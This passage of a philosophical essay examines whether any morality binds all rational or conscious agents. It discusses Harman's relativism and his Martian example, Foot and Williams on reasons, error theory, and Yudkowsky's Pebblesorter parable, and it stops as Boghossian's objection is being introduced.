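# Moral relativism and moral absolutism: can any morality bind all rational or conscious agents?

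## What absolutists and relativists claim

Moral absolutism and moral relativism are rival positions in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgments are and what, if anything, makes them true. Absolutists hold that a single set of moral demands applies to every agent of some very wide kind, such as every rational being, and gives each one strong reason to comply. Relativists hold that moral demands apply only in relation to a moral framework, and that agents who differ deeply enough can be subject to different demands without any deeper shared demand that explains the difference.

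Gilbert Harman, a Princeton philosopher and one of the best-known modern relativists, used to give his students a case that illustrates the dispute. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman describes Martians who land on Earth and cannot be hurt by any human weapon. They do not care about human beings in any way and have no reason to refrain from harming us. He asked his students whether it would be wrong of the Martians to do so.

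Some students said no at once. Others said that it would be wrong and that the Martians had a moral reason to hold back, but withdrew both claims when Harman reminded them that the case excludes every reason. Still others refused to back down. They had taken "no reason" to mean no reason of self-interest, and could not see how the Martians might lack a moral one. Harman takes an immediate "no" as a strong sign of a relativist and a refusal to back down as a strong sign of an absolutist. He also suspects that only relativists would back down. That seems too quick, because his description combines a fact about Martian psychology with a claim about reasons, and an absolutist can grant that the Martians do not care but deny that they therefore have no reason. A student who backs down may only be accepting the terms of Harman's example.

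Harman also defines the two views in terms of reasons. He defines a person's moral framework as a set of demands that determines what is right or wrong for that person in relation to those demands, and that the person has strong reasons to follow. Moral absolutism is the view that one such set applies to everyone and that everyone has strong reasons to follow it. (What kind of reason a binding demand must supply is a separate dispute.) Relativists deny that any act is right or wrong independently of a moral framework, and Harman compares this with motion. An observer on Saturn can correctly judge that Harman is moving while Harman, on Earth, correctly judges that he is not. On this account, motion is real, but things move only in relation to some background.

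Philosophers also use "moral absolutism" for a separate view, that certain kinds of act, such as lying, are wrong whatever the circumstances. Someone who thinks that every agent ought to minimise suffering will approve of a lie that prevents a massacre, but she is still an absolutist in Harman's sense. A relativist may belong to a community whose framework forbids lying without exception, and think that the prohibition does not apply to outsiders.

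### Disagreement, truth and tolerance

People use "relativism" for several views that are weaker than Harman's or irrelevant to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) separates an empirical claim, a metaethical claim and a claim about conduct. Descriptive relativists make the empirical claim that societies disagree about morality deeply and widely, and that these disagreements matter much more than any agreement. An absolutist can accept this, since people disagree about many questions that have an answer.

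Metaethical relativists go further and hold that a judgment such as "polygamy is wrong" is true or false, or justified or unjustified, only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. Their claim about justification is usually that the standards of justification themselves differ, and that there is no rational basis for choosing between them. This is stronger than the undisputed point that one society may have good grounds for a belief that another, with different evidence, has good grounds to reject.

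The call for tolerance is a moral claim about how to treat people with whom one disagrees, usually that one should not interfere when reason cannot settle the disagreement. Most philosophers think that it does not follow from relativism, and Harman's treatment of hostile aliens supports their view. Harman (2015), *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, the Spanish translation of a 1975 paper, has an earlier version of the case with unnamed beings from outer space. He finds it odd to say that these beings ought not to attack us, but adds that we would naturally resist and would judge them terrible enemies to repel or even destroy. In the same paper he complains that critics refute relativism by defining it badly. They have the relativist assert both that there are no universal moral principles and that everyone ought to follow the principles of their own group, which is a universal moral principle.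 A relativist can decline to assert the second claim.

Relativism also differs from two other ways of rejecting objective morality. Error theorists hold that moral judgments are always false, whereas relativists think that many are true relative to a framework. Expressivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes and are not true or false in any substantial sense. They need not be relativists about agents, because they can suppose that their own principles apply to everyone. Harman (1978) makes this point in *What Is Moral Relativism?* about the emotivists, who held an early form of expressivism.

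According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Herodotus and Protagoras appear to have endorsed some form of relativism, but ancient thinkers who doubted objective morality more often became sceptics, who deny that anyone has moral knowledge. Anthropologists revived relativism in the twentieth century. Franz Boas and his students, including Ruth Benedict and Margaret Mead, defended influential versions of it, and in 1947 the American Anthropological Association declared moral values relative to cultures. Philosophers gave the subject sustained attention only in the following decades.

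### Whose framework counts

Relativists can differ over whose norms determine whether an act is wrong. Lecture notes on the philosopher David Lyons, from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, use the example of Claudia's abortion, which Alice condemns and Barbara does not. An agent relativist applies the norms of Claudia's group, because Claudia is the one who acted, so Alice and Barbara cannot ordinarily both be right. An appraiser relativist applies the norms of whoever is judging, so both judgments may be valid if Alice and Barbara come from groups with different norms. Lyons thought that the charge of incoherence applies mainly to appraiser relativists, who seem to end up saying that the same act is wrong and not wrong. Agent relativists face this charge only when the agent belongs to two groups whose norms conflict.

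Neither agent relativism nor appraiser relativism entails the other. For example, a person is a relativist about agents but not about appraisers if she thinks that an act's rightness depends on whether its agent could be brought to care about the consequences, and that anyone who rejects this test is objectively mistaken. People also come to the two positions for different reasons. *A 'Parallel Arguments' Response to Harman's Case for Appraiser Relativism* traces appraiser relativism to puzzlement over moral disagreements that no argument seems able to settle. Agent relativists start by doubting that someone can have a duty that nothing could ever move them to perform.

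The Martians are a test of agent relativism. A human appraiser relativist can say that they do wrong, which is true by human standards, and a Martian can reply that they do not, which is true by Martian standards. Both judgments can be true whether or not the Martians have any reason to stop, and it is this reason that the absolutist and the agent relativist disagree about. Harman's position has elements of both kinds of relativism, since he thinks that plain moral judgments are appropriate only where the speaker, the audience and the agent share the relevant standards.

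### Two people, two moralities

Harman uses "normative moral relativism" for the thesis about agents, that different people can be subject to different ultimate moral demands. He needs the word "ultimate" because everyone agrees that duties vary with circumstances. If Jack borrowed ten dollars from George and Mary did not, only Jack ought to pay George ten dollars, but both Jack and Mary ought to pay their debts. Similarly, Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary ought to drive on the right in France, but both ought to drive on whichever side law and custom designate. Much of the variation between cultures in etiquette, property and family duty may also come from applying the same principles in different circumstances, which an absolutist can accept.

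Saying exactly what "ultimate" means takes more care. One could call a demand ultimate for an agent when no further moral demand on that agent explains, given her situation, why she is subject to it. But perhaps there is always a further demand, without end, and someone who believed this could still be a relativist. Nor will it do to define relativism as the view that no demand applies to everyone, because an absolutist may well think that infants are subject to no moral demands at all. Harman considers leaving infants out and saying that no demand applies to everybody who is subject to any. That would be a very strong thesis, and he also wants room for a relativist who accepts a few universal demands. So he settles on a claim about pairs. Take some moral demand, D, and call the two people A and B. The relativist thinks that these four things can hold together:

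1. D applies to A.
2. D does not apply to B.
3. B is nevertheless subject to some moral demands.
4. No moral demand that falls on both of them explains, given how their situations differ, why D applies to A and not to B.

The case of Jack and Mary fails the fourth condition because both have a duty to pay their debts, and that duty explains the difference between them. A shared demand rules out relativism only if it is a moral demand. If A and B share only a requirement to be rational, and being rational leads them to different moralities, Harman still counts the case as relativism.

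A single pair is enough to make the thesis true. It therefore allows a mixed view, on which a few demands bind everyone and further ultimate demands bind only some. But *Naturalism, Absolutism, Relativism* quotes Harman as finding it obvious, for as long as he can remember, that no basic moral demands apply to everyone.

The third condition complicates the Martian example. If the Martians are subject to no moral demands, they are in the same position as the infants. Absolutism would then be false of any class that includes them, but they would not supply the pair that the relativist needs. To supply it, they must have some morality of their own, perhaps one that governs how Martians treat each other, and Harman's description leaves open whether they do.

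### Who "everyone" is

Absolutists also have to say which agents they mean by "everyone". An agent is anything that pursues aims by acting. A rational agent reasons coherently from its beliefs and aims and takes suitable means to achieve those aims; philosophers dispute whether rationality also requires particular aims. A conscious agent has experiences, some of which may feel good or bad to it. The broader term "optimisation process" covers any system that steers the world towards outcomes that rank high by some measure, whether or not it reasons or feels anything. For example, natural selection favours organisms that leave more copies of their genes, though no thought or experience guides it.

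A moral demand can bind all humans without binding all rational agents. Suppose a demand not to be cruel binds people because all humans have some capacity for sympathy. Martians who can reason but have no sympathy are then a counterexample to the claim that it binds all rational agents, though not to the claim that it binds all humans. An absolutist who wants to include the Martians needs other grounds for the demand, perhaps something in the nature of reasoning. But the classes of rational agents and conscious agents only overlap, and neither contains the other. A demand grounded in reasoning might bind a reasoner that had no experiences, and might not bind a dog, which feels pain and pursues aims but does not reason about principles. A demand grounded in what pain is like for the creature that feels it could bind the dog and not the reasoner.

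The class of all possible minds is wider still, because it includes minds that will never exist. In *Answering Moral Skepticism*, Kagan distinguishes moral truths that hold universally from those that hold necessarily. He notes that every actual society might happen to accept the same moral code, though presumably they could have accepted different ones. Likewise, the rational agents that exist are only some of those that could have existed. One possible mind, however bizarre, can therefore refute a claim about all possible minds without refuting a claim about all humans.

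Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, described minds of this bizarre sort in his parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008). The Pebblesorters are an imaginary species who care only about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They think that even eating and mating are justified only for the sake of the heaps. The correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles, but the Pebblesorters have never worked this out. They go by intuition, and their intuition becomes unreliable as the heaps get bigger. For centuries many of them admired heaps of 91, which is 7 times 13. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, and it ended only when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. (The product of the two is 1,957.)

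The Pebblesorters argue, make mistakes and correct them. Some are relativists who warn that artificial minds might come to approve of heaps of 8. Most find this absurd because they are sure that any sufficiently intelligent mind would see at a glance which heaps are correct.

Yudkowsky describes what the Pebblesorters care about but, unlike Harman with his Martians, does not stipulate that they have no reason to care about anything else. An absolutist can therefore accept the description and still argue that they have strong reason to spare a human who stands between them and a correct heap. The relativist also has a difficulty, because although the Pebblesorters plainly live by demands of some kind, a demand to scatter a heap of 8 may not be a moral one. If it is not, and they are subject to no others, they fail Harman's third condition just as infants do. The four conditions cannot settle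 this because they do not define "moral."

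## What it means for a morality to bind an agent

Someone who says that a moral demand binds the Pebblesorters could mean any of four things:

1. *Application*: the demand applies to them, so that their acts can comply with it or violate it.
2. *Reason*: the demand gives them a reason to comply, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of complying.
3. *Rationality*: they are irrational if they ignore the demand.
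4. *Motivation*: recognising the demand moves them, at least a little, to comply.

Harman's definition of absolutism requires both that a moral demand apply to an agent and that the agent have a strong reason to comply. An absolutist who accepts this definition can still deny that all wrongdoers are irrational, or that recognising a demand always moves people to comply. Each claim can be true of an agent when the next is false, so the claims become harder to defend roughly in the order listed.

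A demand can apply to someone without binding him in any other way. Philippa Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), describes a club secretary who tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room. The member is resigning tomorrow and does not care what the club thinks of him. He still breaks the rule if he brings a lady in, and the secretary need not take back what he said. But the member may have no reason to follow the rule, he need not be irrational to break it, and hearing about it does not motivate him to comply.

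Someone can also fail to act on a reason without being irrational. Bernard Williams, in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle that contains petrol. If he wants to stay alive, he has a strong reason not to drink it. But he would not be irrational to drink it, because he is mistaken about what is in the bottle.

People sometimes fail to act on a demand even when they recognise it and would be irrational to ignore it. Foot says that someone who wants to be a respectable philosopher should get up in the morning and do some work, even if the thought of being one does not move him at that moment. If he stays in bed, he defeats a purpose he still has, which is Foot's test of irrational action. A demand can also move someone without giving her a reason to act. For example, a person with a strict upbringing may feel driven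 to follow a rule she considers pointless.

### Kant's imperatives and the rules of etiquette

Immanuel Kant distinguished two kinds of imperative. A hypothetical imperative prescribes an act as a means to something the agent wants or might want. A categorical imperative presents an act as necessary in itself, without regard to any other end. Foot illustrates the hypothetical kind with a traveller whom we advise to take a certain train because we think he is going home. If he turns out to be going somewhere else, we have to withdraw the advice. Kant also counted rules of prudence as hypothetical, since he believed everyone necessarily desires their own happiness.

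Moral judgments seem to be categorical. If people judge that a man should not have cheated his business partner, they do not withdraw the judgment when they learn that cheating served his interests and that he felt no regret. Kant meant something stronger by "categorical". He thought that a categorical imperative expresses a principle of any will that conforms to reason, so that the cheat is irrational as well as dishonest, and he tried to derive this from the nature of rational agency.

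Foot argues that the way people use the moral "should" does not support this stronger claim, because they use the "should" of etiquette in the same way. Under the rules of etiquette, one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person. This applies even to people who think the rule is nonsense or do not care about etiquette. If a categorical imperative is just a "should" that still applies when the agent does not care about it, then many rules of etiquette are categorical imperatives.

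Kant's defenders would not accept that. They would say that one can reasonably ask why anyone should bother with etiquette, and that its rules deserve no attention until someone gives a reason to follow them. So they must think that moral considerations, unlike considerations of etiquette, have what Foot calls "automatic reason-giving force." Foot complains that philosophers repeat this claim more often than they explain it.

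Foot considers several explanations. One is that the amoralist, who agrees that an act is immoral and does it anyway, is inconsistent. Foot answers that he "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency," because he never accepted the rule he broke and can consistently want other people not to do to him what he does to them. Another explanation is that morality is special because it tells us what we "have to" do. But people ordinarily say they have to do something when someone is forcing them, when they will suffer for not doing it, or when they have accepted a role, as a nurse has to make her rounds. Moral demands are meant to hold without force or penalties, and they are not meant to end when someone resigns, as a nurse's duties do. Foot suspects that the special "have to" is only a feeling produced by strict moral teaching. She compares it to feeling as if one is falling without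 believing it, which leads no one to look for a special sense of "falling" that would make the feeling accurate.

I think this argument succeeds against anyone who infers the authority of morality from the form of moral judgments. It is weaker against Kant himself. Foot holds that to be irrational is to defeat one's own purposes, and Kant would reject this account because he thinks the purposes themselves can also be tested by reason. Foot can fairly reply that he needs an argument for this, but she has not shown that no such argument exists.

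Foot did not conclude that morality is a sham. A person who cares about the suffering of others has a reason to relieve it, and this reason need not be selfish. She suggested that people think of themselves as volunteers banded together against inhumanity and oppression. She points out that during the siege of Leningrad, the citizens were not troubled by the thought that their defence against the Germans depended entirely on one another's loyalty, which no law of reason guaranteed. Foot later retracted her view, as Stephen Finlay notes in *The Error in the Error Theory* (2008). In 1972, however, she could have said that Harman's Martians act wrongly and have no reason to stop, a combination that Harman finds odd.

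### Williams on internal and external reasons

Foot holds that a person who cares nothing for morality may have no reason to be moral. Williams argues more generally that nobody has a reason to do anything unless it connects with something that already motivates them.

Williams distinguishes two ways of understanding the claim that someone has a reason to act. On the internal interpretation, the claim is false unless the act would serve some motive that the person has. On the external interpretation, it can be true whatever the person's motives are. Williams thinks the simplest internal view, that people have a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of their desires, is too crude. A man who doesn't know that his bottle contains petrol has no reason to drink it, though he believes he has. And a person's motives include loyalties, projects, emotional dispositions and concern for others as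 well as selfish desires.

Deliberation can also change these motives. Someone may find a more convenient way to get what she wants, work out how to pursue two aims in one day, or decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to her. She may imagine an outcome so vividly that she stops wanting it. An internal reason is therefore one that an agent could reach by sound deliberation from her existing motives, even if it has not occurred to her yet.

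Williams takes his example of an external claim from Henry James's story about Owen Wingrave. Owen's family insist that he must join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of deliberation from his existing motives would lead him to enlist. If the family still say that there is a reason for him to do so, they must mean an external reason. Williams argues roughly as follows that there are none:

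1. If a consideration is a reason for Owen to act, he could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did.
2. An external reason would exist whatever Owen's motives were, so its existence alone could not explain any of his actions. Only something that motivates him could.
3. A belief might fill the gap. If Owen came to believe that his family's military tradition was a reason to enlist, the belief might move him. But a man who believes this already has a motive to enlist, and so has an internal reason. To find out what an external reason is, we have to ask what Owen would be learning when he first came to believe in it.
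4. It is not enough for his family's speeches to stir him into believing it. He must come to believe it by considering the matter correctly. So the family's claim has to mean something like this: if Owen deliberated rationally, he would come to be motivated to enlist, whatever his motives were to begin with.
5. But Owen has to deliberate from the motives that he has. If they lead by sound deliberation to enlisting, he had an internal reason all along. If they do not, there is nothing from which he could reason his way to the new motive.
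6. Claims about external reasons are therefore very probably all false.

Williams accepts that, on his view, a man who has no interest in his health, even after thinking it through without error, has no reason to take the medicine he needs. But he adds that we are seldom sure of such a case and usually suspect that at some level the man wants to be well. He also allows us to call someone cruel or selfish, or to say that things would be better if he acted differently. He objects to the further suggestion that the cruel man is irrational, which he calls "bluff" when nothing in the man's own motives supports it.

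Externalists, including Derek Parfit, think that people have some reasons to act regardless of their motives. They can reject Williams's assumption that deliberation has to start from existing motives. Perhaps deliberating well sometimes means noticing a reason one had missed. Suppose a callous man has to sit for a week with a stranger in great pain, and by the end he thinks that the pain is a reason to help. An externalist can say that he has noticed something that was true all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) attributes a related argument to Elijah Millgram, who compares reasons for action with reasons for belief. New experiences can give people new reasons to believe things, and Millgram thinks that unexpected pleasures can likewise reveal reasons to act that do not depend on any earlier desire.

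The comparison with belief helps externalists because evidence does not depend on what anyone wants. A husband with overwhelming evidence that his wife is unfaithful has a reason to believe it, however much he would prefer not to. Internalists can answer that belief aims at truth, whereas action aims at satisfying one of the agent's desires. They can also say that we credit people with reasons for belief only because we assume they want the truth. An externalist will deny that action aims at satisfying a desire, so the comparison does not settle the dispute.

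Williams concedes that there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion," but he thinks this only makes it vague which internal reasons a person has. If the callous man's change of heart counts as sound deliberation, however, many apparently indifferent agents may have reasons to be kind, and the internal view excludes much less than it seemed to. If it does not count, Williams has to justify excluding it. He cannot just say that the new motive did not come from the old ones, because externalists deny that it has to.

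The Encyclopedia finds a similar fault in the usual version of the argument, which starts from the premise that a reason must be able to motivate the agent and concludes that he must have a suitable desire. The premise is plausible if it means that a reason must be able to motivate a rational or virtuous version of the agent. But the conclusion requires that a reason be able to motivate him with the psychology he actually has, which is much less plausible. So I don't think Williams refutes a determined externalist, though he does leave externalists with an awkward question. Most of them would agree that Owen has no reason to enlist, and they have to explain what makes his family's claim false if the same kind of claim is true of the callous man.

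### Whether moral judgments claim too much

These arguments form part of a larger conflict, which the Encyclopedia presents as a tension between three attractive claims:

- Some acts are wrong for every agent, whatever that agent wants.
- An act is wrong for an agent only if the agent has a reason not to do it.
- An agent has a reason to do something only if it would serve some desire that the agent has.

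The Encyclopedia calls the first of these "Moral Absolutism", but it covers only application and is weaker than absolutism in Harman's sense. Suppose that ordering a genocide served some of Hitler's desires and frustrated none. Then three claims can't all be true: that the order was wrong, that wrongdoers always have a reason to act otherwise, and that people have a reason to do something only if it would serve their desires. Foot rejects the second claim, and externalists reject the third. Harman, who ties moral demands to internal reasons, denies that any act is wrong for every agent. Michael Smith takes a middle position: people's reasons depend on what they would want if they had full information and had resolved the conflicts among their desires. He is optimistic that everyone would then want the same things.

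J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce reach a bleaker conclusion. They think people who make moral judgments are committed to the view that wrongdoers have reasons to act otherwise, regardless of what they want. They also think no such reasons exist, so the judgments are not true. In *The Myth of Morality*, Joyce (2001) divides the case for this error theory into a conceptual step, which establishes what a term means, and a substantive step, which shows that nothing in the world fits that meaning.

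Joyce's model is phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning bodies released. They could point to any flame and agree that phlogiston was escaping, but phlogiston did not exist. The belief that combustible bodies store and release such a substance was so central to the concept that chemists could not drop the belief and keep the concept. Joyce suggests using translation to test whether a belief is this central. Suppose a foreign people had a word that worked rather like "phlogiston" but denied the belief. If we would refuse to translate their word as "phlogiston", the belief is central to the concept.

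Mackie's conceptual step starts from an account of "good". A good car satisfies what people require of cars, and a good chess move satisfies what somebody trying to win requires. In Joyce's summary, non-moral requirements always come from someone's purposes or decisions, but people who call an act morally good imply that some requirements come from nobody's. Mackie's substantive step is to claim that all requirements come from people. He does not object to the rules of chess, which apply to players regardless of what they want, because nobody thinks those rules have any further authority.

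Joyce's main evidence about moral judgments comes from how people condemn and blame. Finlay reports that Joyce points to the Nazis, whom people condemn without asking whether they cared about morality. People also resist adding that the Nazis did wrong only from the point of view of those who accept morality. Joyce also argues that blaming someone means judging that he failed to respond to reasons that had authority for him. Since people blame wrongdoers whatever the wrongdoers' aims, they must think that moral reasons have authority over everyone. For the substantive step, Joyce accepts Smith's view that people have reason to do what a better-informed version of themselves would want them to do. But he thinks that what this version wants depends on the actual person's starting desires, so people whose desires start far apart may never come to want the same things.

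Finlay agrees with Mackie and Joyce that nothing has authority over people regardless of their concerns, but he denies that moral judgments presuppose such authority. People may assume that morality has authority over everyone without this being part of what "wrong" means, just as almost everyone assumed for centuries that water was an element, yet often said true things about it. Finlay thinks moral judgments are relative to ends or standards, usually those of the people judging. This explains why we condemn the murderer Charles Manson without asking what he cared about. Finlay notes that we can likewise agree that an apple is bad without supposing that its badness has any authority for the apple.

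Finlay has a similar reply about blame. We do not generally blame people who ignore good reasons to look after themselves, so failing to respond to a reason is not enough to attract blame. Perhaps we blame people for acts that come from a bad character, whether or not they had a reason to act otherwise. Moral arguments between people who share no moral ends would be harder to explain, but Finlay doubts that such arguments are common. Opponents of abortion, for example, try to show that a fetus is an innocent person because they assume that the other side already objects to killing innocent people. If someone condemns a person who shares none of her ends, she speaks as if he shared them, as a way of demanding that he should.

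Joyce answered that Finlay had attacked the wrong claim, because Joyce's argument and Mackie's concern the "objectivity" of morality, not its "absolute" character. Finlay replied that both words are too vague to use without a definition. I doubt that ordinary usage could decide between the two accounts, since people would say much the same sentences on either. Joyce seems right that many speakers want to say more than that Manson violated our standards. But as Finlay suggests, this wish may reflect what they hope to achieve by speaking rather than what their words mean.

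The dispute between Joyce and Finlay matters less than one might expect to whether any morality binds every agent. Both would agree that if Manson really had no concern that morality could appeal to, he had no authoritative reason to hold back, and an absolutist has to reject that claim. They would disagree about whether it is true that he acted wrongly, which Finlay would affirm and Joyce would deny.

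### The four claims applied to the Pebblesorters

The example is again the human who stands between the Pebblesorters and a correct heap, and the demand is not to kill her. The table assumes that sparing her would not serve anything the Pebblesorters care about.

| Claim about the demand | Absolutists | Relativists |
|---|---|---|
| It applies to the Pebblesorters | Yes | Appraiser relativists: yes, by human standards. Agent relativists: no |
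| It gives them a strong reason | Yes | Agent relativists: no. Appraiser relativists can say either |
| They are irrational to ignore it | Kantians: yes. Others can say no | Agent relativists: no |
| Recognising it moves them | Some say yes, if they are rational | Not necessarily |

Absolutists and many of their opponents can agree that it would be wrong of the Pebblesorters to kill her. Foot could have said so in 1972, and Finlay can too. Absolutists disagree among themselves about how rationality relates to motivation, so a perfectly logical but indifferent Pebblesorter is not by itself a counterexample to absolutism. As with the Martians, absolutists and agent relativists disagree about whether the Pebblesorters have a strong reason not to kill her.

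A reader commenting on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* points out that people are smart enough to tell that a heap of 8 is incorrect, and asks whether knowing this will make them devote their lives to prime-numbered heaps. Presumably it will not. We can apply the Pebblesorters' standard accurately without being moved by it, and few of us would think we were ignoring a reason to build prime-numbered heaps. An absolutist has to explain why a Pebblesorter who understands human morality, and is equally unmoved by it, is in a different position.

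Smith would say that a fully informed Pebblesorter whose desires did not conflict would come to want what we would want in the same condition. Joyce would expect it to want better heaps. The story fits Joyce's answer better, since the Pebblesorters correct their mistakes about heaps without coming to care about anything new. But Yudkowsky made the story up, and his Pebblesorters are still far from fully informed.

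## Harman's argument that agents are subject to different moral demands

Many relativists argue from the fact that people disagree about morality. In his 1978 paper, Harman starts instead from the question of what it takes for a demand to apply to someone. His argument has two premises:

1. A moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or fails to accept it only because she is ignorant of relevant non-moral facts, has not reasoned something through, or has a non-moral mental defect such as irrationality or confusion.
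2. Some people reject certain moral demands, and no failing of this kind explains why.

In Harman's sense, accepting a demand means intending to act on it. The word "non-moral" is essential because, if a lack of compassion counted as a defect, an absolutist could say that callous people reject the demand to be kind only because of this defect, and that the demand therefore still applies to them.

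Harman gives a strong and a weak version of the second premise. The strong version is that for every moral demand, there is someone who rejects it without any such failing but is subject to some moral demands. Together with the first premise, this implies that no moral demand applies to everyone who is subject to moral demands.

The weak version concerns two people, A and B, and one demand, D. D applies to A. B is subject to some other moral demands but rejects D, and not because of any failing. Neither of them accepts a more basic demand that explains why D applies only to A, or would accept one if not for some failing. By the first premise, D does not apply to B, and no such basic demand applies to either of them. This is the relativism that Harman defined with his four conditions.

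An absolutist who thinks that all of morality is the same for everyone has to resist even the weak version. One who claims only that a few demands, such as a ban on torture, bind everyone can accept the weak version and has to resist only the strong one. The strong version is much harder to support because it requires a clear-headed dissenter for every demand.

The argument also assumes that A and B are subject to some moral demands. The first premise doesn't guarantee this, because it only specifies when a demand fails to apply. An error theorist could accept that premise and still hold that no moral demand applies to anyone.

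The argument is valid, so an absolutist whose view conflicts with the conclusion must deny a premise. Externalists can deny the first and hold that moral demands bind even agents who could never reason their way to accepting them. Kant denied the second, holding that every rational agent would accept the same demands if it knew the facts and reasoned well. Later arguments for absolutism also deny one of these two premises.

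### Whether demands bind only those who could accept them

Harman supports the first premise by contrasting morality with law. A law applies to anyone in its territory who meets certain conditions, whether or not they have any reason to obey it. A moral demand, he thinks, gives everyone it applies to a compelling reason to comply. He also thinks that someone has a compelling reason to do something only if there is sound practical reasoning that would lead her to decide to do it, given enough knowledge and intelligence. It follows that a moral demand does not apply to a person who could not reason her way to accepting it. Harman's view of reasons is close to Williams's account of internal reasons.

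The moral philosopher William Frankena thought that "reason" was ambiguous here. A motivating reason could move an agent to act, while a justifying reason is a reason to think that she ought to act. On this view, moral demands may always supply justifying reasons but only sometimes motivating ones. Harman answers that nobody has produced evidence of the ambiguity, and that the account of justifying reasons is circular. He argues that thinking you ought to do something means thinking you have reasons to do it. If those are justifying reasons, then thinking you ought to act only means thinking you have a reason to think you ought to act.

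That is a fair criticism of Frankena's definition, but externalists don't need the definition. They can say that a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, without defining it in terms of "ought". Harman admits that his first premise may be impossible to prove, and claims only that there is a strong case for it.

The classroom dialogues about the Martians in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing* seem to strengthen that case. All the students connect wrongness with reasons. Even those who refuse to back down accept this connection and reject Harman's stipulation instead. None of them says, as Foot could have in 1972, that the Martians act wrongly but have no reason to stop.

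But the first premise also requires a connection between the reasons an agent has and the demands the agent could come to accept. The dialogues don't support this connection, because Harman stipulates both the Martians' indifference and their lack of reasons. He also describes types of exchange from his classes without saying how common each was.

### Whether anyone rejects a demand without making a mistake

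Harman takes his first example for the second premise from Richard Brandt's study of the morality of the Hopi, a Native American people. Harman finds it plausible that a typical middle-class American is subject to a demand not to inflict needless suffering on animals. By Brandt's description, a typical Hopi does not accept a demand that strong, and this does not seem to be due to ignorance or irrationality. Neither person seems to accept a more basic demand that would explain why this one binds Americans and not the Hopi.

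His second example comes from American society. Harman believes that some professional criminals have no qualms about killing people when they stand to gain from it. He supposes that these men know the relevant facts, have made no error in reasoning and are not mentally ill.

He also explains how rational people could end up with different moralities. In his view, a person engaged in practical reasoning makes the smallest changes to his intentions, beliefs and desires that will make them cohere in a certain way. Two people who start with sufficiently different intentions can both reason well and never converge. A demand that someone already accepts may still not be rational for him, since it may conflict with his other aims.

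These examples make the second premise plausible but do not establish it. The premise is about which demands people would still reject if they knew every relevant fact and had reasoned without error, and nobody has observed people in that condition. Brandt could report only which demands the Hopi accepted. Similarly, a criminal who kills calmly may have avoided thinking about what he does to his victims.

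Harman expected little help from psychology. He cites Brandt's remark, about a related question, that psychological theories give different answers. Gestalt and Piagetian theories supported one answer, while psychoanalysis and Hull's learning theory supported the other. Harman concludes that neither philosophy nor psychology has produced a strong case against the second premise. This is a weaker claim than saying that either has produced a strong case for it.

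Harman's argument therefore depends heavily on his account of reasoning. If sound reasoning always changes a person's attitudes as little as possible, a killer whose attitudes are coherent doesn't need to change them much. An absolutist who denies the second premise has to show that sound reasoning can require more change than this, and identify the killer's mistake.

### Shared principles and real disagreements

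One objection to relativism is that it depends on a universal principle. If a demand D applies to person A and not to person B, something about them must explain the difference, and the explanation will be a general principle about who is subject to D. For example, an existentialist who thinks that people are subject only to the principles they accept still seems to believe in at least one demand that applies to everyone, which is that people should not be hypocrites.

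Harman agrees that there is a general principle but denies that it must be a moral demand. D applies to A and not to B because, given what each already accepted, it is rational for A to accept D but not for B. The only demand they need to share is the demand to be rational. This reply works, but it makes Harman a relativist about morality and not about rationality.

Frankena objected that relativism violates universalisability, the principle that anyone who judges an act right must make the same judgment about any relevantly similar act. He thought that people who do not accept this principle are not entitled to use moral words. Harman grants that many people may use moral words in a way that presupposes the principle. He replies that if the presupposition is false, they can change how they use the words, just as physicists kept using "simultaneous" and "mass" after Einstein argued that their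 earlier use involved a false presupposition.

Harman also accepts half of the principle. He says that if it is wrong of someone else to do something, it would be wrong of me to do it in a similar situation. A relativist normally judges other people only by demands that she and they both accept, so whatever she condemns in them would also be wrong of her. She does not accept the converse, because an act that would be wrong of her may not be wrong of someone who rejects the relevant part of her morality.

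A third objection, which Harman takes from Charles Stevenson, is that relativism turns real disagreements into misunderstandings. If one person says abortion is wrong and another says it is not, and each is talking about her own standards, both may be right. They would not be disagreeing, just as two people who correctly report the weather in different towns are not disagreeing.

Harman answers that a relativist who makes a plain moral judgment presupposes that her audience shares the morality she is speaking from. Two relativists who argue about hurting animals therefore assume that they are discussing the same set of demands, and if they are, they really disagree. If they discover that their moralities differ, they have to stop making plain judgments to each other or say which morality they have in mind. A relativist can also argue with an absolutist by making judgments relative to the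 absolutist's morality, much as a modern physicist can disagree with a Newtonian about an object's mass by choosing a suitable frame of reference.

He says that this answers only part of the objection, and it does fail where the conflict is deepest. Two people who learn that their moralities differ may oppose each other over abortion as fiercely as before, but Harman's relativists can no longer express that opposition in a plain moral sentence.

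In *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?*, the philosopher Stephen Stich raises a related problem for Harman's claim that no moral framework is the true one. On deflationary theories of truth, calling a sentence true adds nothing to asserting it. Stich argues that someone who thinks it wrong to kill animals for food must then also think it true that this is wrong, and so cannot agree that no framework is true. Harman replies in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing* that the deflationary rule does not cover sentences whose truth depends on who is speaking or from where. For example, if Jack says "I am sick", we do not decide whether he is right by asking whether we are sick.

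### Boghossian's objection to the comparison with physics

Harman compares moral relativism to relativism about motion and simultaneity. Paul Boghossian, in *Relativism about Morality*, explains the second comparison using Einstein's example of a train. A man in the middle of a moving boxcar sends light towards both ends. For him, the light reaches both walls at the same time, but for someone on the platform it reaches the back wall first, because that wall is moving towards the light. Neither frame of reference is privileged, so two separated events are simultaneous only relative to a frame.

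To treat morality the same way, we would replace "is wrong" with "is wrong relative to F" and add that no F is privileged. Boghossian asks what F could be and argues that neither available answer gives relativists what they want.

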